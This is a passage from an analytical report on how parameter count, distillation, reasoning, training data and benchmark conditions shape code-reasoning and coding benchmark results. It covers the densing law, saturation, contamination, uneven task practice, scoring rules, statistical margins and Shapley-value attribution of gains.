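On LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B scored clearly higher than models with 30 to 235 billion parameters. It beat LongCat Flash by less than a point, and LongCat Flash did better on OJBench. GLM-5 beat VibeThinker-3B by 5 points on LiveCodeBench and by 16 on OJBench, where scores are lower and leave more room for differences. Xu and colleagues took many of the other models' scores from published reports, so the test conditions may differ.

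Another test used 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, with four attempts at each. VibeThinker-3B succeeded in 123 of the 128 attempts, one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. GLM-5 succeeded in only 98, although it led on the other two coding tests. Because the contests are recent, VibeThinker-3B is less likely to have seen the problems in training, but the change in ranking is a reason not to rely on any one set of contest problems.

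Xu and colleagues attribute the lower GPQA score to a knowledge gap. They propose that a model can reason toward a checkable answer with few parameters but needs many to hold broad knowledge. Newer models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, which supports the claim about knowledge. The GPQA scores are less convincing evidence, because Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters, scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B and also beat GLM-4.5-Air. Part of VibeThinker-3B's gap may therefore come from its specialized training or its older base model.

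### Generation and tier in 32 models

These reversals are selected cases. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared models more systematically in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They grouped 32 models from seven families into three successive stages and, where possible, two tiers, with a flagship model in one and a smaller or cheaper "compact" model in the other. Each model completed 119 functions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, with 100 attempts per function. One set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another whether it resisted an attack. The study is mainly about security, but it also shows how functional correctness changed.

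Google's models allow the clearest comparison. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% for the flagship Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for the later flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The compact Gemini 3.7 Flash produced about as many programs that were both working and secure as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and about 5 percentage points fewer that worked but were insecure. This implies that about 89% of its programs worked, which is about 20 points above the old flagship and about 5 below the new one.

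Generation mattered much more than tier here, as it did in the SWE Atlas scores of Google's Flash models. But a new generation brings several changes at once, such as reasoning before answering, which the two newer models do and Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't. Santos de Moura and colleagues also warn that because the benchmark is older than most of the models, its tasks may have entered their training data and inflated the improvement.

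Google doesn't publish its models' sizes, but sizes are public for the open families, whose results were mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced working code nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many total parameters. GLM-4.7 Flash, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion and came out a month earlier. In Qwen's newest stage, the compact model is dense, so all 27 billion of its parameters are active, while the flagship has 397 billion in total but only 17 billion active.

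The second-stage flagship models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot were slightly less likely than their first-stage predecessors to produce at least one working program in 50 attempts. The Qwen flagship had grown from 235 to 480 billion parameters and now specialized in code, but it had lost its reasoning mode. The Z.ai and Moonshot flagships kept both their size and their reasoning, so changes in size or reasoning can't explain their decline. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested changes in security for statistical significance but not these changes in functional correctness, so the differences may be noise.

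### Distillation: scale spent elsewhere

A small model can also benefit from scale that its own parameter count and training compute don't reflect. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The teacher answers many questions, developers often filter out its wrong answers, and the student trains to predict the remaining answers token by token. If developers have access to the teacher's internals, they can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the chosen token alone.

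VibeThinker-3B depended on this step. Xu and colleagues had "strong teacher models", which they don't name, write several solutions to each problem. They discarded solutions that failed checks and kept the full reasoning for the rest. VibeThinker-3B started reinforcement learning with many examples of successful reasoning that it hadn't had to discover itself.

WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B fine-tuned on data distilled from OpenAI's GPT models, so comparing the two holds the base model and parameter count fixed. Gu and colleagues report that WizardCoder scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama. But it did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval, and it did significantly worse on input prediction. Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT-generated text, beat most larger models on HumanEval and was among the worst on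 CRUXEval.

Distillation can produce a large gain on one coding benchmark without improving code reasoning. It helped code reasoning much more in the CodeReasoner experiments, which first used QwQ-32B's worked solutions to teach the student model to trace programs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Those solutions came from the teacher, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 32B. Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, tens of thousands of times the compute used for CodeReasoner's reinforcement learning. Attributing all of it to one student would be unfair, since the teacher has many other uses. But leaving it out makes the student's performance look independent of large-scale training, when the training method depends on having a strong teacher.

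### The densing law

The densing law attempts to put a rate on how quickly small models catch up. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed it in late 2024. They first trained a series of small reference models with one recipe and fitted curves that link size to loss and loss to benchmark scores. For any other model with N parameters and a score S, the curves give the size N_ref(S) that a reference model would need to get the same score. The model's capacity density is

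ρ = N_ref(S) / N

A 7-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues calculated this for dozens of open models and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached over time:

ln ρ_max = At + B

Here t is time, and A and B come from the fit. The highest density doubles every ln(2)/A, which they estimate at about 3.5 months. If the trend holds, the size needed to match a fixed score after t months is

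N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t/3.5)

After a year, density has grown by a factor of 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8. A model with 34 / 10.8 ≈ 3.2 billion parameters should then match a 34-billion-parameter model that had the highest density when it came out.

The CRUXEval scores from Hui and colleagues happen to fit the law well. Code Llama 34B came out in August 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B about 15 months later. The law predicts that a model with 1.7 billion parameters could match Code Llama 34B after that interval. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B scored below Code Llama 34B on both tasks and the 3B model scored above it, so the matching size was probably around 2 billion. However, this comparison covers only one pair of model families on one benchmark. Code Llama 34B also may not have had the highest density of its time, in which case it was easier to match than the law assumes.

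The law measures only the saving in parameters. Its reference curve assumes a fixed amount of training data, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on more tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B has an eleventh of Code Llama 34B's parameters, but by the estimates above, its training took only about 18% less compute. A tenfold gain in density therefore doesn't mean a tenfold saving in training compute, although a smaller model is still cheaper to run.

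The rate also depends on the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues used tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and writing short programs. Models of a given size have barely improved at recalling obscure facts, but on contest programming they have improved faster than the law predicts. DeepSeek-R1-0528, from May 2025, has 671 billion total parameters and scored 68.7 on LiveCodeBench v6. The law predicts that thirteen months later a model would need about 51 billion parameters to match that score, but VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2 with 3 billion. On GPQA Diamond, the same small model trailed DeepSeek-R1-0528 by almost 11 points.

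Contamination could make density appear to grow when it hasn't. Newer models have had more chances to train on a given benchmark, and a memorized answer raises N_ref(S) just as much as a correctly reasoned one. CRUXEval appeared in January 2024, after Code Llama but before Hui and colleagues finished collecting their data, which included public GitHub projects created before February 2024. They removed training text that shared ten consecutive words with test questions, but CRUXEval isn't among the benchmarks they list as examples. There is no direct evidence that their models trained on it, but the comparison with Code Llama is still uneven because only the newer models could have.

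Finally, the trend line follows the best models, so it is a poor guide to a typical new release. StarCoder2 7B and Qwen2 7B both disappointed when they were new, and neither would have set a density record. Records can also rise because developers release more models, since the best of 50 will usually beat the best of 5 even if the average stays the same. SWE-2 Flash matched a model ten times its size on one benchmark but trailed it on four others, so whether it looked like a record or a failure would depend on the benchmark. A developer can use the law to estimate how small a competitive model might soon be, but not to predict whether a particular small model will beat an older large one.

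## How benchmarks and test conditions distort comparisons

In August 2025, several of the best models scored between 95% and 98% on CRUXEval, too close together to rank. On a harder test of the same skill, two models with almost identical CRUXEval scores were 13 points apart. Tests that are too easy hide the effect of model size. Leaked questions and differences in how much models were trained on the task can also hide it, while tight limits on output length can exaggerate it. On a test with only about 100 questions, a small model can outscore a large one by chance.

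### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when several models score so close to 100% that it can no longer separate them. *STEPWISE-CODEX-Bench* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported CRUXEval scores of 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.0% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 97.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 95.3% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 is about 5 of CRUXEval's 800 questions, a difference chance could easily produce.

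Yan and colleagues at ByteDance built a harder benchmark, SX-Bench, by combining simple functions into larger programs in Python and Go. The programs average eight or nine functions each. In one part, the model decides whether given outputs match given inputs. In the two counting parts, it works out how many basic operations, such as additions, a program performs. Programs average 15 operations in the easier counting part and 69 in the harder one.

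OpenAI's o3 did best on the harder counting part, with 78.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.3%, Doubao-Seed-1.6 58.9% and DeepSeek-R1 54.6%. Some of this spread comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to get every item in a question right. Each question has several items (nine on average in the harder part), so small differences in accuracy per item become large differences in the score, as in tracing a long program. The rule can therefore exaggerate the effect of model size.

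The results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family show how much the effect of size depends on the difficulty of the test (A3B and A22B give the active parameters):

| Model | Matching outputs, reasoning on | Harder counting, reasoning off | Harder counting, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.1% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.6% | 4.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.7% | 3.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.8% | 4.8% | 29.4% |

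Qwen3-32B led Qwen3-14B by 15.9 points on the harder counting questions with reasoning on, but by only 0.8 points, or 4 questions out of 504, with reasoning off. Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of reasoning. That may be true, but both models scored near zero without reasoning because the test was too hard, and such low scores hide the effect of size just as scores near 100% do.

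The 15.9-point lead may be too large. Yan and colleagues limited each response to 16,000 tokens and always had the model choose its most probable next token. Twist and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models run out of tokens more often than larger ones, even with twice that limit, so some of Qwen3-14B's errors may be unfinished answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored lower than Qwen3-32B, although it has seven times as many total parameters but fewer active ones.

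Saturation also affects tests of practical software work. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the top five models on SWE-bench scored within 1.3 points of each other, while their scores on GPQA's science questions spanned 9.1 points.

Models with the same score can still differ in ability, and their written solutions may reveal this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment limited to tasks that the best earlier models had all solved. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one. On coding tasks, hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge more than tripled the error. The method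 is not reliable enough to replace harder tests, because judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models.

### Questions that models have already seen

A fixed set of questions can also become too easy because models have trained on it. To avoid this, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests, records when each one appeared, and tests a model only on those published after its training data ends. The version described in the paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Models had to write programs and predict what a given program returns. They also had to state the correct output for an input using only the problem's description, which is one part of writing a test.

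DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode, but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. There are only about 20 LeetCode problems per month, so monthly scores are noisy, but a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance. Harder problems are also an unlikely explanation, because most other models had no such drop. The instruction-tuned version showed the same pattern in output prediction.

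Overfitting to a familiar test can make a small model look as good as a large one. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, ahead of Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+. But the DeepSeek model scored only 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, where Command R+ did much better. Jain, Han and colleagues found this pattern mainly in fine-tuned open models, and suspect that the models' fine-tuning data was too narrow.

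Contamination could also exaggerate the effect of size, since larger models generally memorize more, but memorization also depends on exposure to the benchmark during training. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) measured how accurately models reproduced five-token sequences from Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. Code Llama 7B and Gemma 2 27B both scored 64%, although Gemma is almost four times as large.

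*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared test writing for functions whose tests already appeared in a large public collection of training data and functions whose tests did not. All were complex Python functions with at least ten independent paths through the code. Across 12 models, the average mutation score was 50.8% for functions with tests in the collection and 40.2% for the 3,909 functions without them. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because functions that programmers have already tested may be easier to test.

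Models' success at writing tests correlated with their ability to write code at 0.79 on the unleaked functions and 0.52 on the leaked ones. With only 12 models, this difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if leaked tests hide real differences in ability, including those due to size.

### Overfitting to Python

Even new problems can favor some models if they are all in one programming language. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, extended LiveCodeBench's code-writing problems from Python to 11 other languages. Many of the original tests call a Python function directly, so they converted them into plain text input and output that works in any language. They then ran 24 open models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025:

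| Model | Python | Rust | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 20.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5% | 31.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.9% | 40.7% | 48.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 2.8% | 22.7% |

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B beat Qwen3-235B-A22B in Python with about a seventh as many parameters, but its average across all 12 languages was less than half the larger model's. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such gaps to training that concentrated on Python. They caution that a model with the right method may also fail in an unfamiliar language because it reads the input or formats the output incorrectly.

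Testing only in Python understates the effect of size in the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-32B led Qwen3-8B by 11.3 points in Python, 14.7 on average across languages and 19.6 in Rust. The scaling laws for separate languages suggested the opposite, because loss fell faster with size in Python than in Rust. But those experiments used the same amount of data for each language. Released models have probably seen far more Python than Rust, and larger models may be better at applying what they learned in one language to another.

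### Practice on the task

Training can raise a benchmark score even if the training data includes none of the benchmark's questions. A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose data by how much it improves benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this legitimate, but say it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of this training than others.

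They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks, neither of which involves code. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K has math word problems. They fitted the formula

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

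The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each benchmark and tested it again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only some of the older models practice, those models gained a lead over the rest much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared once all the models had practiced. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format but a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. If newer models had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats.

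Uneven practice hid the effect of scale. Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing, so larger models seemed to offer no benefit. After equal practice, Pythia improved with compute in much the same way as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Among the older models, compute accounted for 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B performed about as well as the older, larger Llama 2 70B because it was trained on far more text. The two models took similar amounts of compute to train.

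Testing models after equal practice shows what they can do with the same preparation, but people who use a model as released still benefit from any practice it has already had. The study also predates today's heavy use of reinforcement learning, so its results may not hold for current models.

The same method could work for code reasoning. Training on execution traces prepares models for CRUXEval, so a comparison of old and new models could first train all of them on the same traces. The CodeReasoner experiments did something similar with two sizes of one model, and the larger model's lead shrank from 12 points to 7. Giving models the same training therefore doesn't always make size look more important.

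### Scoring rules and test conditions

In a September 2026 study, the largest model in one family scored lowest. Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, asked 100 questions about IPPL, a C++ library for particle simulations. The questions were about what the code does, where things are and how to use them, so the test is related to code reasoning but doesn't measure output prediction. For each question, their software searched the project and passed relevant code and explanations to the model. GPT-5.5 then compared the answer with a reference answer and gave 1 point, half a point or nothing. They also tested three of the models in Claude Code, where the model has to search the project itself:

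| Model | Purpose-built search | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.720 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.685 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.665 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.795 | – |
| Qwen3.5 32B | 0.765 | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.710 | – |

Nobile and colleagues say the reason for the reversal is unclear, but they point out that the benchmark rewards short, specific answers, while large models often give broader ones and lose points for irrelevant detail. If this explains the reversal, the scoring rule hides an advantage of larger models that might matter to someone who wants a fuller explanation.

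Partial credit also affects the models' ranking. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B gave 60 fully correct answers and the 7B model gave 59, but the 7B model ranked higher with partial credit because it had 26 partly correct answers to the 14B model's 17. The 32B model, with 55 fully correct answers, ranked last with or without partial credit.

The search software also gave the 7B model explanations of the code along with the code itself. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 14B and 32B parameters had written these explanations before any questions came in, so the 7B model's score of 0.720 depended partly on work by larger models.

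In Claude Code, without those explanations, the 7B model's score fell by 0.200 and the 32B model's by 0.105, which put the 32B model ahead. The search method may not be the only cause, because the Claude Code prompt also required the model to answer all 100 questions and save the results in a file with a set format, which is harder than answering one question at a time. The scores reflect the test conditions as well as the model, as they did with the step limits, harnesses and refusals in SWE Atlas.

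Less visible settings can have a similar effect. Alibaba reported LiveCodeBench scores of 57.5% for Qwen3-8B and 65.7% for Qwen3-32B, a gap of 8.2 points. Ivanova and colleagues tested the same models on Python problems from the same period and got 49.1% and 64.3%, a gap of 15.2 points. They used a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable next token more often. This may have caused more repetition in the smaller model, but they did not test that explanation.

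### How large a gap needs to be

Even under identical conditions, a different set of questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates how much a score varies for this reason, and about twice the standard error in each direction gives a 95% interval. In the IPPL study, the standard errors were 0.037 for the 7B model and 0.041 for the 32B model. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin for the difference between them is

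1.96 × √(0.037² + 0.041²) ≈ 0.11

The 7B model's lead was only 0.055, so either model could be slightly better. The same is true of the 32B model's lead of 0.040 in Claude Code. But the 7B model's drop of 0.200 between the two setups is well outside the margin of error. The study is therefore good evidence that the setup matters but weak evidence that larger models do worse, since if three sizes of a model were equally good, the smallest would still come first about one time in three.

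Repeated runs make the calculation harder, as with the 270 runs (three for each of 90 tasks) behind each Test Writing score in SWE Atlas. For a score p from n independent results, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a score of 50%, this gives about ±6 points for n = 270 and about ±10 for n = 90. The right margin depends on how often the three runs of a task agree. If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, the second and third runs add no information, and there are really only 90 results. In general, the margin is

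1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 270 × (1 + 2ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is ±6.0 points for ρ = 0, ±8.4 for ρ = 0.5 and ±10.3 for ρ = 1.

The published SWE Atlas intervals for scores near 50% are about ±5.9 percentage points, as expected for 270 independent runs. They are too narrow for judging how well a model writes tests in general, because they leave out some of the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were included in the benchmark. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a paper on how models judge evidence, similarly warns that its 40 rated outputs from 8 task templates are not 40 independent tasks.

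The number of independent results affects how reliable GLM-5.2's 12.7-point lead on Test Writing is over GLM-5, a model of the same size. With 270 independent runs per model, the margin for the difference is about ±8 points, so the lead looks reliable. With 90 independent results per model, the margin is about ±14 points, and the lead could be chance. GLM-5.2's 27.6-point lead on Codebase QnA is large enough to be reliable in both cases.

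Because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, a paired comparison can settle some of these cases without any new tests. Suppose models A and B each attempt 90 tasks once, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 32 | 13 |
| A fails | 4 | 41 |

A solves 45 tasks (50%) and B solves 36 (40%). Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of ±14.5 points for the 10-point difference, so it could easily be chance. But the models had the same result on 73 tasks, and only the other 17 tell us which one is better. Of these, A won 13 and B won 4. The paired margin is

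1.96 × √([(13 + 4)/90 − 0.10²] / 90) ≈ 0.087

or ±8.7 points. The interval for A's lead is now about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero. With three runs per task, the same approach works if we first average each model's results on each task and then compare the averages task by task.

Paired comparisons require each model's result on every task, but leaderboards usually show only averages. Pairing also reduces only random error. If GLM-5 did worse because it had half as many steps as GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2's lead in a paired comparison would still include that effect.

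## How to divide a gain among its causes

On a test of predicting long program outputs, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% without reasoning, and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 71.0% with it. The switch to the larger model accounts for either 1.5 or 26.8 of those 58 points, depending on whether we count it before or after the addition of reasoning. Most comparisons of released models are harder to interpret, because size, data, release date and developer all change together. Studies of many models can predict scores fairly well from size and compute, but that doesn't show what caused the scores.

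### Two changes and four scores

The scores come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, which tested both models with reasoning on and off:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 71.0% |

The highest score is 58.0 points above the lowest, and each change's share of that gain depends on which comes first. Switching to the larger model first adds 1.5 points, and turning on reasoning then adds 56.5. Turning on reasoning first adds 31.2 points, and switching models then adds 26.8.

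The routes disagree because the larger model gained much more from reasoning. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. The size of the interaction is

71.0 − 44.2 − 14.5 + 13.0 = 25.3 points

Neither change produces these 25.3 points without the other. A common way to divide them is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for games in which several players cooperate:

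Size: (1.5 + 26.8) / 2 = 14.15 points

Reasoning: (31.2 + 56.5) / 2 = 43.85 points

The two values add up to 58.0 and do not depend on which change is made first, but splitting the interaction equally is a convention. The larger model's value of 14.15 points is the average of its gain without reasoning, about 1.5 points, and its gain with reasoning, 26.8 points, so it does not match what a user would gain in either case.

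The division also depends on the task. These are the results for all four tasks in the study:

| Task | Total gain | Size counted first | Size counted second | Average for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 79.3 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 8.25 |
| Long output | 58.0 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 14.15 |
| State inside loop | 52.8 | 0.2 | 36.3 | 18.25 |
| State after loop | 39.8 | 0.5 | 25.3 | 12.90 |

On short outputs, the order hardly matters, and size gets about 10% of the gain. On values inside a loop, it gets about 35%.

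Because both models score so low without reasoning, some of the interaction could come from the percentage scale. Odds, the number of right answers per wrong one, are less affected by low scores. On long outputs, the larger model's odds were 1.1 times the smaller one's without reasoning and 3.1 times with it, so the interaction remains on the odds scale.

The two models come from different developers, so "size" in these calculations also includes every other difference between them. Within one family, the interaction can be much smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed with reasoning, on both contest programming and terminal tasks. Those are different tasks, so we can't infer from them how the two DeepSeek models would compare on long outputs.

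The CodeReasoner experiments also provide four scores from one model family, but the second change is training instead of reasoning. The larger model scored 12.3 points higher than the smaller one before training and 6.9 points higher after it, so size accounts for an average of 9.6 points of the total 25.0-point gain. The larger model's odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times the smaller one's before training and 1.6 times after it, so most of the narrowing in points comes from both models getting closer to 100%.

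### Why a good prediction can give the wrong cause

All four combinations were available in these examples. With released models, most combinations are missing. Suppose a developer releases a 10-billion-parameter model in 2023, a 20-billion one in 2024 and a 40-billion one in 2025, and improves its training data every year. The models score 30, 40 and 50. Three explanations fit these scores perfectly, and all three predict that an 80-billion-parameter model will score 60 in 2026:

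| Explanation | 80B, 2026 data | 80B, 2025 data | 40B, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling in size adds 10 points | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Each year's better data adds 10 points | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Each adds 5 points | 60 | 55 | 55 |

The explanations lead to different predictions only for models that break the pattern, and the developer has no commercial reason to build those. A forecast based on size alone will work as long as the developer keeps improving its data at the same rate, but it may fail for someone who doubles a model's size and changes nothing else.

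Real models follow the pattern less strictly, so a statistical analysis can partly separate the causes. But developers decide which models to publish, and this can distort the results. Suppose small models' scores are spread evenly from 20 to 40 and large models' scores from 40 to 60, so the true gap between their averages is 20 points. If developers don't release models that score below 35, the published small models average 37.5 and the gap shrinks to 12.5. Size then appears to matter less than it does. Selection could also exaggerate the effect of size, for example if developers withhold low-scoring large models but release every small one.

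### Predicting the scores of 92 models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* covers 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Besides each model's size and training tokens, Liu and colleagues recorded details of its design and the share of its training data from sources such as code, books and the web.

Many developers don't publish the makeup of their training data, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used another language model to sort them by type. For models whose data is public, the share of code in these texts had a correlation of 0.68 with the share in the training data, and the correlation for web text was 0.92.

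They then used decision trees to predict benchmark scores. A decision tree sorts models into groups with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters, and predicts a score for each group. The software built 50 or 100 small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To test the predictions with cross-validation, the researchers split the models into three sets, fitted the trees to two of them and predicted the scores of the third, repeating this until each set had been the test set. They repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds.

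HumanEval was the only coding benchmark among the 12 they used. These are the average errors in predicting its scores:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Median score of the other models | 11.79 points |
| Simple formula with size and tokens | 8.61 points |
| Decision trees with size and tokens | 8.08 points |
| Decision trees with size, tokens and design features | 6.93 points |

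The design features, which here include facts about the training data, reduced the error by 1.15 points, or about 14%. The reduction ranged from 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues picked the features by how much they lowered this same error, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

Size and tokens reduced the error by 3.71 points compared with guessing the median, about three times as much as the design features. This doesn't show that scale caused three quarters of the gains on HumanEval, because the researchers always included size and tokens first, so scale got credit for any information it shares with design. For example, if models trained on more tokens also tend to be trained on more code, the token count already predicts some of the benefit of code. The two-by-two tables have the same problem of order.

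A feature can also improve a prediction by identifying a model's family. The collection contains 17 Pythia models, which share most of their design. If a technical detail is common in Pythia models and rare elsewhere, the trees can use it to predict the family's low scores, even if the detail itself has no effect on performance.

### The share of code and the effect of architecture

Apart from scale, the share of code in the training data was the most informative feature for predicting HumanEval scores. Liu and colleagues divided each prediction among the features with a method based on Shapley values. More code raised the predicted HumanEval score and lowered the predicted scores on several language benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that 15 to 25% code is a reasonable compromise. However, the method shows which features the trees used to predict scores, and these may not be the features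 that made the models better.

To check the result, the researchers trained models with 460 million parameters on several mixes of code and ordinary text. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, and everything except the mix stayed the same. The table shows the loss on correct HumanEval solutions and on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. Lower is better:

| Share of code | HumanEval loss | LAMBADA loss |
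|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 |

Raising the share of code in the training mix from 10% to 20% lowered the HumanEval loss by 0.183, and raising it from 20% to 30% lowered the loss by only another 0.019. Since only the mix changed, this is evidence that more code caused the improvement, at least in small models early in training. These results don't show how many more HumanEval problems a large model would solve, and the experiment didn't test code reasoning or test generation.

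Architecture mattered less. Liu and colleagues compared models with and without particular design choices on about six benchmarks, adjusting for size and tokens. They also corrected for a kind of publication bias in which noisy results get attention when they happen to be large. After the correction, a popular way of encoding the position of each token was associated with 1.5 more points, and a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside the network with 2.3. A more efficient form of attention was associated with 3.4 more points, but the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 6.3. Most other choices had effects close to zero or too uncertain to interpret.

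Even these small effects may not be causal. Design choices change in popularity over time, so the apparent effect of a recently popular one may partly reflect better data or newer training methods. The correction also can't account for unreleased models.

The study's results apply only to dense models without post-training, because Liu and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts and post-trained models. Most of today's strongest open models are in the excluded groups. Few of the 92 models studied have more than 50 billion parameters, and decision trees predict scores poorly beyond the range of the data they were fitted to.

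### The best score at a given level of compute

Zhang and colleagues took almost the opposite approach, studying post-trained models with pretraining compute as the only predictor. Their S-shaped curve for each benchmark has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and q is the score that 98% of models with that compute should stay below. The curve starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. To place it near the top of the data, the fitting method penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it.

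The researchers used a high percentile of scores instead of the single best score, which can be misleading. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on hard math problems. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate why, but note that such isolated results can come from overfitting or leaked questions.

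They divided the models into four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025, and tested each period's curve on the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four cover general knowledge, difficult science questions and two kinds of reasoning. But the best scores on hard math problems kept rising at the same level of compute, and instruction following also shifted in the earliest comparison.

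Two things make this stability less impressive. The later periods were only three months long, so the curves had little time to become outdated. And a curve that is much too high cannot miss the target by more than 2 points, because at most 100% of models can be below it. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points on average in later periods, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. On a second measure, which penalizes curves for being too high, the S-shaped curve reduced the error by about a fifth.

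In a more convincing test, Zhang and colleagues evaluated 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, with math again the main exception.

Coding wasn't among the subjects tested. Code reasoning may behave more like math than like general knowledge, since both have answers that a program can check, which makes them suited to reinforcement learning. If so, the best attainable output-prediction score at a fixed level of compute has probably been rising. Meta's 29-point gain from execution traces, with the same compute, is some evidence of this.

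These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because the best score at a given level of compute can stay the same while design and data determine how far below it a particular model falls.

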